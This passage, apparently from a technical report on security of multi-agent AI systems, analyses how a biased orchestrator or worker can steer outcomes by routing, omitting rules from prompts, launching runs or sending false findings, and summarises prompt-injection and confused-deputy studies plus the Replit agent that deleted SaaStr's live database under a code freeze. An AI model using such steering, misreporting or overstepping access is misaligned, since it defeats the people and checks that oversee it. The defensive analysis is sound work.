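Random assignment removes the orchestrator's choice of workers or order. If code draws the order of votes in the example with fixes A, B and C, C wins a third of the time whether or not the orchestrator aims for it, so the leverage is zero. This holds only if the draw is final. An orchestrator that can run the job up to three times gets C with probability 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70, which raises its leverage to 0.37. Random assignment also doesn't match tasks to skills, so it suits a pool of similar reviewers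 better than a team of specialists.

Asking each reviewer for a full ranking would work better than shuffling the votes. Code could then check whether one fix beats each of the others, and refer the choice to a person if the preferences form a cycle.

In independent aggregation, something other than the orchestrator combines the answers, such as code that counts them. This protects against a bad orchestrator but gives bad workers more power. Three colluding debaters out of five would win every plain majority vote, but they won only 28% of the time under MADBench's orchestrator, which could weigh the evidence. A second model could instead combine the answers without choosing who produced them. A single compromised component would then control either the assignments or the final answer, but not both. Two compromised components could still cooperate.

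### Detecting and undoing biased routing

An orchestrator that controls routing can choose outcomes as well as block them, for example by setting the order of votes. It can only choose from the options that workers propose, unless it also writes the final answer.

The orchestrator affects every worker on the job, including those it does not select. Its effect on other components usually ends with the job, but a saved workflow script repeats the same routing each time it runs.

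The logs record who did what and when, but they rarely give grounds for suspicion, since most assignments have a plausible explanation. Rerunning part of the job is more informative. An operator can give the same three reviewers the same fixes in the other two orders and see whether the winner changes. If it does, the order mattered, but the orchestrator may not have chosen it to influence the result.

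An operator can replace the orchestrator or set a fixed order of tasks before the next job. Reversing the last job is harder, because a fair rerun has to include the workers and options that the orchestrator left out.

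## Writing other components' instructions

Even if code assigned every task and fixed the order of the work, the web shop's orchestrator could still write the prompt that tells a coder what fixing the export bug involves. A worker often starts with only its standing instructions and one task prompt, so whoever writes that prompt sets the worker's goal, supplies most of its facts, defines when the work is good enough and decides what information to leave out.

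Suppose the shop's owner writes: "The March export leaves out the 31st. Please fix it today, but don't run anything on the live orders database. The last test there emailed 2,000 customers." The orchestrator could send the coder either of these prompts.

> *First prompt.* The March export leaves out the 31st because of the month-end function in the date file. Fix the function, run the export and confirm that the 31st appears. Use only the copy of the orders database. The owner has ruled out the live one because a test there emailed customers. You are done when the export is right and the tests pass.

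> *Second prompt.* The March export leaves out the 31st because of the month-end function in the date file. Fix the function, run the export and confirm that the 31st appears. You are done when the export is right and the tests pass.

Everything in the second prompt is true, and the prompt looks fine. A careful coder might even choose the live database because it has the latest orders. The coder can't refuse to break a rule it has never seen, and a reviewer given the same description of the job would have no reason to object.

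Suppose a coder uses the live database half the time if it hasn't seen the rule, and never if it has. If an orchestrator always omits the rule, the coder will use the live database with probability 0.50. But honest orchestrators also forget things. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real coding sessions lost 37% of users' statements about what to leave alone. If an honest orchestrator omitted the rule that often, the baseline would be 0.37 × 0.50 = 0.185, and the leverage would be 0.50 − 0.185, or about 0.32. If it forgot the rule in only one job out of twenty, the leverage would be about 0.48, but a missing rule would look much more suspicious.

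### How models rank instructions by source

Developers train their models to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has five levels of authority and a category with no authority.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI's adjustable rules and system messages |
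| Developer | The company or person building the application |
| User | The person using the application |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override |
| None | The model's own earlier messages, tool results and quoted text |

A higher level overrides a lower one, and a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither announcement mentions a change to this order.

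A task from an orchestrator doesn't fit neatly into the table. The application, not the model, labels each message with its source, so if the scaffold delivers the task as a user message, the worker should treat it as a user's request. The label gives the task this authority even though a model wrote it, which would otherwise suggest that it has none.

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, an instance of Claude that directs others counts as their operator, their user or both. (An operator is a business or person that builds on Claude.) Whatever the subagents send back counts as information, and the orchestrator doesn't have to follow any instructions in it. An AI agent that isn't one of Claude's principals, such as the other side's agent in a negotiation, has no authority over Claude.

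OpenAI's documentation is less explicit. The multi-agent feature of its Responses API, which developers' programs use to call its models, labels each message between agents with a type (such as a new task), a sender and a recipient, but not a level of authority. The lead agent chooses how much of its conversation each subagent receives.

Ranking instructions by source mainly protects a composite from outsiders, such as people who write hostile web pages. It makes the composite more vulnerable to a bad orchestrator, because it trains workers to trust the component that writes their tasks. Anthropic wants Claude to follow unexplained instructions from an operator if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. For example, an airline might forbid its customer-service assistant to discuss the weather, probably so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays.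 A worker could similarly mistake an instruction to skip the refund tests for an attempt to save money.

The ranking is also only a learned tendency. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

### Invisible orchestrators

In the example above, the coder knows that an orchestrator wrote its task. Fukui tested what happens when workers don't know that a coordinator exists. The groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents described earlier had a hidden coordinator, a declared leader or no leader. In three of the six conditions, every agent also had a long ethical preamble in its prompt, with six principles and a self-check before each reply.

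In 180 of the 365 runs, the agents discussed an ethical dilemma in which an automated system ran the building where they lived. Its demands escalated from political statements to choosing someone to send out into the freezing cold. In the other 185 runs, the agents reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 runs and none in 60.

Agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write a private monologue. The main measure for the dilemma was a "dissociation index":

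index = z(monologue share) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the average run. With the ethical preamble, groups with a hidden coordinator averaged a z of 0.65 and groups with a visible leader averaged −0.34, a difference of about one standard deviation. Fukui registered this hypothesis after collecting the dilemma runs but before analysing them.

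A good part of that difference may come from the coordinator's instructions. Hidden coordinators spent 44% of their actions on monologue, compared with 22% for visible leaders. But their prompt had told them that the others couldn't directly see their statements, so it isn't surprising that they spoke less in public. Coordinators account for about half of the difference in monologue between the two kinds of group. Workers account for the rest, spending 11% of their actions on monologue under hidden coordinators and 5% under visible leaders.

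The paper's title also claims that invisible orchestrators suppress protective behaviour, but the experiment measured this by counting keywords. The table shows the average number of protective words per agent in dilemma runs with the ethical preamble. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | Hidden coordinator | Visible leader | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator or leader | 44.8 | 45.6 | none |
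| Other agents | 24.0 | 26.1 | 30.7 |
| All five agents | 28.2 | 30.0 | 30.7 |

The drop from 30.7 to 24.0 shrinks to 8% when averaged over all five agents, and Fukui doesn't seem to report a separate significance test for this smaller gap. The original drop is larger because the leaderless average includes the agent with the cooperative-leader persona, who had the coordinator's role in the other groups and used far more of these words there. A companion index that subtracts protective words was highest in the groups with a hidden coordinator, but it also counts monologue and sexual words, so it can't isolate the effect either.

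The software reviews showed no difference based on who was in charge. All 125 groups given specifications with planted errors found at least one. The keyword scoring was crude, since all 60 clean specifications also triggered some keywords, though far fewer of those for the two technical errors.

All the main results come from one 2025 model playing characters for fifteen turns, without tools or persistent state. Fukui dropped a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, because the share of its groups that found any error fell from 89% to 11% over three small pilot rounds. A check with Sonnet at a less random setting had only nine runs, and its confidence interval included zero. Fukui therefore calls for replication on other models. The coordinator also had no goal of its own, so the experiment can't measure leverage. The most relevant result here may be that a keyword search found no sign that any worker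 suspected a hidden coordinator, though it could have missed subtler suspicions.

### Refusal as a check

An orchestrator that can only write prompts needs workers to carry out any harm it intends. Those workers have limits that come from their training, not the prompt. No message can override OpenAI's root rules, and Anthropic wants Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful an instruction could be. If these limits hold, writing instructions gives the least leverage over the worst outcomes. An orchestrator could easily get workers to add a package it favours to the code, but would struggle to get them to publish customers' addresses.

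One refusal may not stop an orchestrator, though, because it can try again with a fresh worker that has no record of earlier refusals. If each worker refuses 90% of the time and refusals are independent, the probability that at least one of ten workers complies is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Copies of one model given the same prompt probably wouldn't refuse independently, but the orchestrator can reword the prompt. OpenAI's multi-agent feature sets no fixed limit on how many subagents a run can create.

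A refusal may also never reach a person. In the same feature, a subagent's final answer goes to the agent above it, which may be the one whose instruction it refused. OpenAI doesn't want its models to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. That rule is sensible for a worker that sees only part of the job and could easily be mistaken, but it means the orchestrator may be the only one that knows about the refusal. The scaffold could fix this with little effort by logging every refusal and pausing the job until a person has read it.

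The evidence on how well refusal works is thin and mixed. Fukui's coordinators gave no harmful orders for workers to refuse. In Liu and colleagues' debate system, a compromised orchestrator caused unauthorised reads by adding instructions to the task text. This shows little about refusal, because a worker that doesn't know what is authorised has no reason to object to reading a file. More encouragingly, some of the later sessions in Das and colleagues' experiment flagged inherited notes that called for especially harmful actions. A better test would give the same worker the same harmful instruction from a person and from an orchestrator and compare refusal rates.

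The main objection is that an orchestrator can divide a harmful job into parts that each look harmless, so no worker sees anything to refuse.

### Showing workers the original request

Workers could instead receive the original request along with their own part and see who asked for it. This would solve the problem in the database example, because the coder would see the owner's rule even if the orchestrator left it out. It helps less with a divided job. If the request itself is harmful, each worker can see what it is contributing to. But if an honest user has a bad orchestrator, any one part may fit the request, and only someone who sees all the parts together could notice a problem. A reviewer could check the full set of prompts against the request before work starts, but this would require another model call and add another component that can block the job.

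Code has to copy the user's request to the subagents, because an orchestrator that forwards the request can also edit it. OpenAI expects a model that delegates work to keep its subagents within the scope the user agreed to, and to pass on any order to stop. This safeguard relies on the orchestrator, so it doesn't help if the orchestrator is the component misbehaving. OpenAI also suggests recording the scope in a structured form, and a scaffold could attach that record to every task automatically.

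The scaffold should also label messages carefully. If it sends the owner's request and then the orchestrator's task, both as user messages, the task overrides the request wherever they conflict. Giving the owner's text developer-level authority would prevent this, but it would also let users override the developer's rules. OpenAI's rules allow a better arrangement, because an instruction can give quoted text limited authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop lets customers' quoted preferences affect only the assistant's style, so the assistant adds the thank-you message a customer wants but refuses the request for free shipping. The scaffold could likewise quote the orchestrator's task and tell the worker to follow it only as far as it fits the owner's request.

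The owner's request is about thirty words, so copying it to four workers uses few tokens. Sending each worker an orchestrator's full history of 100,000 tokens would use 400,000 tokens before any work began. It would also defeat one purpose of subagents, since OpenAI recommends separate contexts to keep unrelated lines of work from interfering with one another.

More workers would also see private details they don't need, and any hostile text in the request would reach all of them. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in a productivity article without noticing that it ends with an instruction to forward sensitive emails. If four workers receive that article, any one of them could follow the instruction. On balance, it seems worth sending every worker the user's own words and restrictions, but not the whole history.

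### Standing prompts and training data

Standing prompts, such as Symphony's template file and Claude Code's role files, affect every run that loads them, while a task prompt affects only one run. Coding agents edit files, so unless these files are protected, an agent may be able to rewrite the instructions for its own role or another.

Some of these files have more authority than an ordinary document. OpenAI normally gives tool results no authority, but it assumes that a user who asks a coding assistant to build a feature implicitly wants it to follow relevant instructions in the project's README files, written for people, and AGENTS files, written for coding agents. A coding agent that adds a line to the AGENTS file in March could therefore be instructing other coding agents in June. Retrieved notes can also work like instructions, but only if a search finds them.

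Fukui's ethical preamble gives some idea of how much a standing prompt can do. It lowered two keyword measures, one of deliberation and one of attention to the other agents as individuals, by more than a standard deviation each. Who coordinated the group made no significant difference to either. The same text changed how all five agents wrote, though presumably not as its author wanted, since it was meant to make them more careful and they showed fewer signs of weighing the question.

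Training data have even wider influence, because they shape every role that runs on the resulting model. Developers use models to write and grade some of these data, so a component with that job could influence its successors without leaving them notes. Anthropic believes that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often changes its wider character. For example, training it to always recommend professional help might teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

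A model also learns through training which instructions take priority and when to refuse, so a component that altered the training data could weaken both safeguards. It would probably struggle to produce a specific outcome, though, because it can't easily predict how the new model will generalise from the altered examples, and unaltered data would dilute them.

### Tracing and correcting instructions

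A component that writes instructions can choose outcomes directly by making its own goal the worker's goal. Components in the other positions mostly have to influence outcomes through which notes a worker sees or which worker gets the job. The instruction writer is limited by what the worker can do and what it will refuse.

A task prompt directly affects only one worker, and its effect normally ends with the episode. A standing prompt lasts until someone edits it, and the effects of training data last until the operator replaces the model.

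Prompts are plain text, so anyone who can read them can easily spot an added instruction. Noticing an omission requires comparing the prompt with the original request, which some systems make difficult. OpenAI's Responses API identifies the sender and recipient of each message between agents, but provides the messages only in encrypted form. OpenAI's separate Agents API includes the text of these messages when it is available, though the live stream of events isn't a full transcript. The application can also look up each subagent's saved history.

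An operator who finds a bad line in a standing prompt can quickly restore the previous version if the file has a version history. Finding the work the line affected takes longer, because the operator has to know which runs loaded it. Bad training data are the hardest to correct, since deleting the examples does not change a model that has already learned from them.

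## Control of tools, permissions and budgets

An instruction, however well written, changes the web shop's code only when a component with the right tool acts on it. All such actions go through the tool gateway. Control over them divides into four positions, which designers can give to different components.

| Position | Who holds it in the web shop | What it could do with its own goal |
|---|---|---|
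| Using a tool | The coder, which can edit a scratch copy of the code | Add the package to its edit |
| Holding a credential | The gateway, which has the password for publishing | Publish a change that no component asked for |
| Granting access | Whoever can edit the gateway's permission list | Let the coder write to the payments folder |
| Metering resources | The gateway, which tracks spending and can stop a run | Stop the run that avoids the package |

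If a component has to send every tool request through the gateway, the gateway can refuse the next one. But a component that holds the password can use it in any job until someone changes it. Anthropic's managed service avoids this problem with its credential vault.

The right to grant access is easy to overlook, but a component that has it could eventually do more than the current permission list allows. To find out whether the coder could ever write to the payments folder, an operator has to check whether the coder is on the folder's permission list, whether it can edit that list, and whether it can change who edits the list. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), use the term hierarchical control for this arrangement, in which another authorisation governs each record of authorisation.

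### Approving a request or filling it in

Suppose the coder asks for the favoured package by name in 5 jobs out of 100. In another 20 it asks for any date package, and ordinary code picks at random from four suitable ones, including the favoured one. The favoured package then ends up in the shop in 10 jobs out of 100.

A gateway that can only approve or refuse requests can't raise that figure if each job allows one request. If the coder tries again after a refusal, the gateway can gradually influence what gets selected, as the tester did by repeatedly rejecting versions. A gateway that also picks the package can raise the figure to 25 immediately, so its leverage is 0.15.

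The same applies to any detail that a request leaves open. For example, when the coder asks to run the tests, the gateway may decide which database they run on. As with routing, fixed code removes this risk, but the risk returns if developers replace the gateway's rules with a model to handle unusual requests.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Limiting access usually starts with the principle of least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's version, every program and user should work with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to check after something goes wrong. In the web shop, it means the searcher can read files but not change them.

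Small privileges don't help much if a program can't keep track of why it has each one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The operating system let a compiler write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

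The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. Limiting the compiler to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it.

Tymshare tried adding a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more. The rules for opening a file had also grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each new exception either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and permit access to it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file, but couldn't give it a ticket for the billing file without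 having one.

### How a read-only worker changes a file

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission, the right to use something directly, from authority, the ability to cause an effect, including through others. Suppose Alice may write to a password file, Bob may send her messages, and she writes whatever he asks. Bob then has authority over the file without permission to write to it.

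The same thing can happen in the web shop. Suppose the orchestrator can edit a settings file that lists the shop's outside packages, but the searcher can only read it.

1. The searcher wants the package in the shop. If it tried to edit the settings file, the gateway would refuse.
2. It reports to the orchestrator that the month-end function fails because the package is missing from the settings file.
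3. The orchestrator takes this as a finding and asks the gateway to add the package.
4. The gateway confirms that the orchestrator may edit the file and approves the request.
5. The coder finds the package already installed and uses it.

The gateway has enforced every rule correctly, and its log records the orchestrator as the author of the edit. If the orchestrator adds the package after 40 in 100 dishonest reports from the searcher, and after 2 in 100 honest ones, the searcher's leverage is the difference between the two rates, 0.38.

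Miller shows why a permission list can't rule this out. One safe way to bound a component's authority is to consider only who can reach whom and assume the worst about everyone's behaviour. This bound is useless in a composite where every worker reports to an orchestrator with broad write access, because it allows every worker to change anything the orchestrator can. A tighter bound takes behaviour into account, for example by showing that a component writes only approved text. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of these bounds for a small programming language. An orchestrator that runs on a language model is harder to bound this way, because researchers can measure how often it follows a bad report but can't prove that it never will.

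Hardy's approach also needs adapting, because an orchestrator that had to use the searcher's permissions for anything the searcher suggested could never act on a finding. As a compromise, it might work for the scaffold to issue a write ticket for the files that the owner's request concerns. The ticket would cover the date file but not the settings file, though somebody would have to work out the list of files for each job.

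Authority to read can pass through another component in the same way. In *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a database agent can retrieve private records only if the person using the composite has the right to see them, so an outsider without that right can't get them with any prompt. But the outsider can plant text in public data for the agent to read while handling a privileged employee's request. The agent then has the employee's access, and the text may induce it to fetch the private records.

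### Hostile content and the component that runs code

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, found confused deputies in three open-source frameworks for building composites, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They placed hostile content on web pages and in files, then had a user make an ordinary request, such as asking for a description of the page. The agent that read the page usually couldn't run programs. It passed on text that looked like an error report, and in response, the system sent the attacker's program to the component that could run it.

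Averaged across models, hostile web pages got the program to run in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. One combination reached 100%. The averages are approximate. For AutoGen with a fixed order of agents, the reported figure is 58%, but the four models' separate rates average about 77%. Unequal numbers of runs might explain the gap.

In the baseline tests, older templates for planting instructions in content succeeded in at most 1% of trials, and GPT-4o never ran a harmful program when the user asked for one directly. With the hostile page, it ran one in 58% to 90% of trials. Refusal by one agent didn't always stop the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the program, but another agent wrote it with a warning not to execute it, and the code-running component executed it.

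These models date from 2024, and newer ones resist crude attacks better. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about a store of fictional records. Planted instructions failed wherever they tried them. Forged records sometimes worked, especially when a weaker subagent read them. With one set of five forged documents, Opus 5 accepted the false claim once in 180 trials when it searched the store itself, 75 times when it delegated to Claude Haiku 4.5, and never when it delegated to another Opus 5.

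The paper concludes that a composite is as safe as its weakest agent. That holds for forgeries the stronger model would catch, but GPT-5.6 Sol on its own accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 trials. The attack also led only to a wrong answer, which is much less serious than running a hostile program. It didn't work in a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with one search.

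Other recent tests found composites vulnerable to hostile content. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) attacked a system of six agents. The most dangerous category of attack, which included hostile responses from outside services that the code agent interpreted, succeeded 43% of the time overall. Attacks through the messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) measures separately how often attacks reach an agent and how often they then work. Claude models were exposed to more attacks in multi-agent systems than as single agents, but once exposed, they resisted equally well in both. The GPT models resisted less well in multi-agent systems.

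*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows that protecting every agent separately can still leave a gap between agents. The paper studies CaMeL, a defence that splits an agent into two models. A planner sees only trusted instructions and writes a program that fixes which tools to call. A second model reads untrusted data but has no tools, so hostile text can't add an action to the plan.

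The researchers gave this protection to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a hidden request to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans correctly. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into the notification agent's task, where it counted as a trusted instruction, and the notification agent emailed the data to the outsider.

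Their fix passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark of such attacks, 12.9% succeeded without a defence, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the fix. Protecting individual agents therefore stops nearly all of the ordinary attacks that would otherwise succeed, while the separate channels close a gap that a deliberate attacker could exploit. The separation makes some legitimate tasks fail, though less often with stronger models.

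### The deleted SaaStr database

An agent with more permissions than it needs can do damage even without an attacker or a hidden goal. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still had credentials for the live database, and its task seemed to require a database change. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

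The researchers rebuilt the incident offline to test whether the shared database could have been the cause. An agent had to fix a bug in a demo application under a code freeze. In one version, running the tests wiped the production database. In the other, otherwise identical version, the tests used a temporary database. Current models destroyed the production data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it.

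The difference between these two rates has the same form as leverage, but it measures the effect of the shared database, since the agents had no goal of their own. The comparison can't establish exactly what happened at Replit, because the researchers had no access to the company's logs and had to fill in some details. But it shows that the shared database is enough to cause such a loss, and that a rule in the prompt is a poor substitute for withholding the password.

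The pattern extends beyond Replit. Across 108 rebuilt cases, agents running on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, but in at most 1% when the researchers removed the suspected cause. Of the 72 incidents that had harmed someone outside a test, 62 involved no attacker.

### Budgets decide which work survives

A component that controls compute, money or time can steer a job without editing any files. It can extend one worker's run, start more copies of another, and end a third before it finishes. If it can see the work in progress, it can use these powers to choose between results.

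Suppose each coder run in the web shop fixes the bug with probability 0.6, and 5% of the working fixes use the favoured package. An honest orchestrator starts coders one at a time, up to a limit of n runs, and submits the first working fix. An orchestrator biased towards the package keeps starting coders, up to the same limit, until a working fix uses it. If none does, it submits an ordinary fix it kept in reserve. The package ships with probability 0.05 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ) under the honest orchestrator and 1 − 0.97ⁿ under the biased one.

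| Runs allowed | Chance of a working fix | Package ships, honest orchestrator | Package ships, orchestrator with its own goal | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 50 | over 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Every coder in this example is honest and receives an honest prompt. The first five runs make the job reliable, and the next forty-five add leverage but almost no further reliability. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which may not be true for copies of one model.

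A meter that records only the number of tokens used can stop a long job, and it may favour quick fixes over thorough ones. It can't select results like this, because token counts don't show which run contains the package.

Starting a new component can also widen access. In the programming model that Miller describes, a component that creates another is at first the only one that can reach it, and can give it only access that the creator already has. Many composites don't follow this rule. In Claude Code, for example, a role file specifies which tools a new teammate may use. If an orchestrator without write access can start a coder that has it, the orchestrator gains authority to write, even though its own listed permissions haven't changed.

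### Expiry, caps and approval

Short-lived credentials limit how long a component can keep access. If a password expires after an hour, later runs can't use it even if they find it in a note. But an hour is plenty of time to delete a database, so expiry would have done little for SaaStr unless the credential also excluded the live data. The main drawback is that long jobs may lose access halfway through a change. Automatic renewal solves that, but it lets whoever controls renewal decide who keeps access.

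A spending cap works well when the job is easy relative to the cap. In the table above, with a limit of five runs, 99% of jobs still get a working fix and leverage falls to 0.09. For a bug that each coder fixes only 10% of the time, the same limit would leave 59% of jobs unfinished. The cap also has to cover the whole job, including any workers that other workers start, because an orchestrator could get around a per-run limit by starting more runs.

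Separate approval means that a component can't authorise its own actions. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that sensitive access require two keys held by different people or programs, so that one mistake or breach of trust isn't enough to compromise security. In a composite, a person or another model could hold the second key. The compromised orchestrator in MADBench could execute its own unauthorised writes without a second key.

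Asking the user to confirm actions was among the best defences in the incidents Wang and colleagues rebuilt, and none of the five models caused harm when it was used. But if the shop's gateway handled 200 requests a day and each took 30 seconds to judge, someone would spend an hour and forty minutes a day on approvals, and would probably read the last ones less carefully than the first. It makes more sense to ask only about actions that are hard to reverse. The approver should also see the exact command, because a component with its own goal could write a misleading description.

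The same study also tested a simpler measure, which was to follow each tool output with a warning that named the danger, such as tests that wipe the live database. The warning reduced harm for all five models, to 2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the danger left harm at 83% to 98%. Such warnings help an agent that has overlooked something, but there is little reason to expect them to stop one that is deliberately pursuing the harmful result.

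### What each position can change, and for how long

The five questions give different answers for the four positions.

| Position | Choose or only block? | How many components does it reach? | How long does it last? | Who can see it? | How can someone revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | Chooses, within the tool's limits | Those that use the changed file or data | As long as the change remains | Anyone who reads the gateway's log | Withdraw the tool and undo the change |
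| Holding a credential | Chooses, in any job | Everything that depends on what the credential opens | Until it expires or someone changes it | Perhaps only the outside service, if the holder bypasses the gateway | Change the credential |
| Granting access | Chooses who can act | Every component that receives access, directly or through another | Until someone removes the grant | Anyone who reads the permission list | Remove the grant and any that followed from it |
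| Metering resources | Only blocks, unless it can see the work or choose what to start | Every run that it starts, extends or ends | Usually one job, though the selected work remains | Anyone who compares the ended runs with the surviving ones | Set the limits in code and rerun the ended work |

The log is least helpful when a component acts through another component's permission. In the settings-file example, the log records an authorised edit by the orchestrator, and only the searcher's report shows where the idea came from. If an operator responded by replacing the orchestrator, the searcher could still do the same thing again.

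Withdrawing access also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The shop can remove an unwanted package from its code in a few minutes, but it can't recall an email that has reached an outsider. It can recover a deleted database only if someone kept a backup that the agent couldn't delete.

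## How workers steer an orchestrator

In the settings-file example, the searcher couldn't edit anything, but it got the package installed by sending a false finding to an orchestrator that could. The orchestrator made the decision, but nearly everything it knew about the matter came from the searcher. In the web shop, the orchestrator sends tasks and instructions to its workers, and they send back reports, which a worker can use to influence what the orchestrator decides next.

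### The right to decide and the information behind it

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Real authority depends on who has the information. If a manager signs every contract but reads only an assistant's summaries, the manager has formal authority, but the assistant may have much of the real authority.

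Suppose the searcher reports in every job that the fix needs its favoured package, which is true in 5 jobs out of 100. The orchestrator independently checks a share p of the reports, finds the truth whenever it checks, and accepts the rest. It then installs the package with probability (1 − p) + 0.05p. With an honest searcher the probability would be 0.05, so

searcher's leverage = (1 − p) + 0.05p − 0.05 = 0.95 × (1 − p)

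The searcher's leverage is 0.76 if the orchestrator checks a fifth of the reports and 0.48 if it checks half. The orchestrator has to check about nine reports in ten to bring the leverage below 0.10.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior and an urgent decision. If the orchestrator in the example has time for only ten checks, it can cover half of 20 reports but only a tenth of 100, and the searcher's leverage rises from 0.48 to 0.86. Abedini and colleagues found that adding honest workers dilutes a bad one's influence, but their agents all discussed the same question. When each worker reports on a separate part of the job, adding workers can have the opposite effect, because the orchestrator has less time for each report.

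Occasional checks work better if the orchestrator remembers the results. If it checks one report in five, it accepts an average of four false reports from the searcher before catching one. If it keeps a record of that catch, it can check everything the searcher sends from then on.

Some reports are also much easier to check than others. The tester can check the searcher's claim that a function fails without the package by running the function, but checking the claim that nothing else in the forty files matters means reading them all again. A searcher therefore tends to have more real authority over what it leaves out than over what it asserts. If the orchestrator asks another worker to do the checking, some of the real authority moves to that worker.

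Aghion and Tirole also argue that giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative, but the superior loses some control. Language models may not need that encouragement, but the orchestrator faces a similar choice. If it repeated every search itself, it would keep control but lose most of the benefit of having a searcher.

### Faulty workers in different teams

Early experiments measured how much one bad worker disrupts a system, not how much leverage it has. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six existing systems on coding, maths, translation and text evaluation, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its role description to make it produce errors that were hard to spot or by using software to insert errors into its messages.

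Average scores, out of 100, fell by 23.7 points in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. They fell by 10.5 points in flat systems, where agents communicate as equals, and by only 5.5 in hierarchical ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the higher-level agent, which receives several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one.

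But the structures differed in more than hierarchy. In both linear systems, the faulty agent was the coder, so the agents after it had only faulty code to work from. In one hierarchical system, it was one of two debaters in front of a judge. The smaller drop may come from having a second opinion, which a flat or linear team could also have. In some debates, the inserted errors even improved the result. The faulty agent also didn't give the final answer in any of the six systems, so the study can't show what a faulty judge or orchestrator would have done.

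*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compares team structures more fairly by giving the same tasks to several kinds of team. Each team had four specialist agents with tools and worked in one of five fields, such as law or healthcare. In one of the six attacks, a single compromised agent gave false, inconsistent or nonsensical output. The table averages results for the seven models tested in all five teams, with 50 tasks per model.

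| Framework | How the team works | Average attack success rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Orchestrator plans and delegates | 43% | 20% and 60% |
| AutoGen | Agents take fixed turns | 50% | 26% and 66% |
| AutoGen | Each agent picks the next | 51% | 28% and 70% |
| CrewAI | Orchestrator plans and delegates | 49% | 34% and 62% |
| CrewAI | Agents work in a fixed order | 58% | 40% and 84% |

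Teams with an orchestrator did better in both frameworks, but only by seven to ten points, and the smaller gap could be partly chance. The choice of model made a bigger difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

These rates also measure disruption. The judging model counted an attack as successful if the compromised agent caused the user's task to fail, and the agent had no particular outcome to pursue. The attack that planted an instruction in a tool's output is a better guide to leverage, because it succeeded only if an agent called a specific harmful tool, which honest agents would hardly ever do. In AutoGen, this attack worked in 27.4% of cases with an orchestrator and 56.4% with fixed turns, so the orchestrator seems to have stopped a good share of the planted instructions. However, the attacker was an outsider, not a worker with its own goal.

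Kavathekar and colleagues also tried an agent that used only persuasion to influence the others. It failed with every model and in every team, and they suggest that current agents are fairly robust to persuasion. That seems too broad, since the stubborn agents in Abedini and colleagues' experiment changed some honest agents' answers even from the outer positions of the star. A worker with a plausible false finding may not need to persuade anyone, because the orchestrator expects findings from it and has no reason to treat this one as an argument.

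### An orchestrator that can't look for itself

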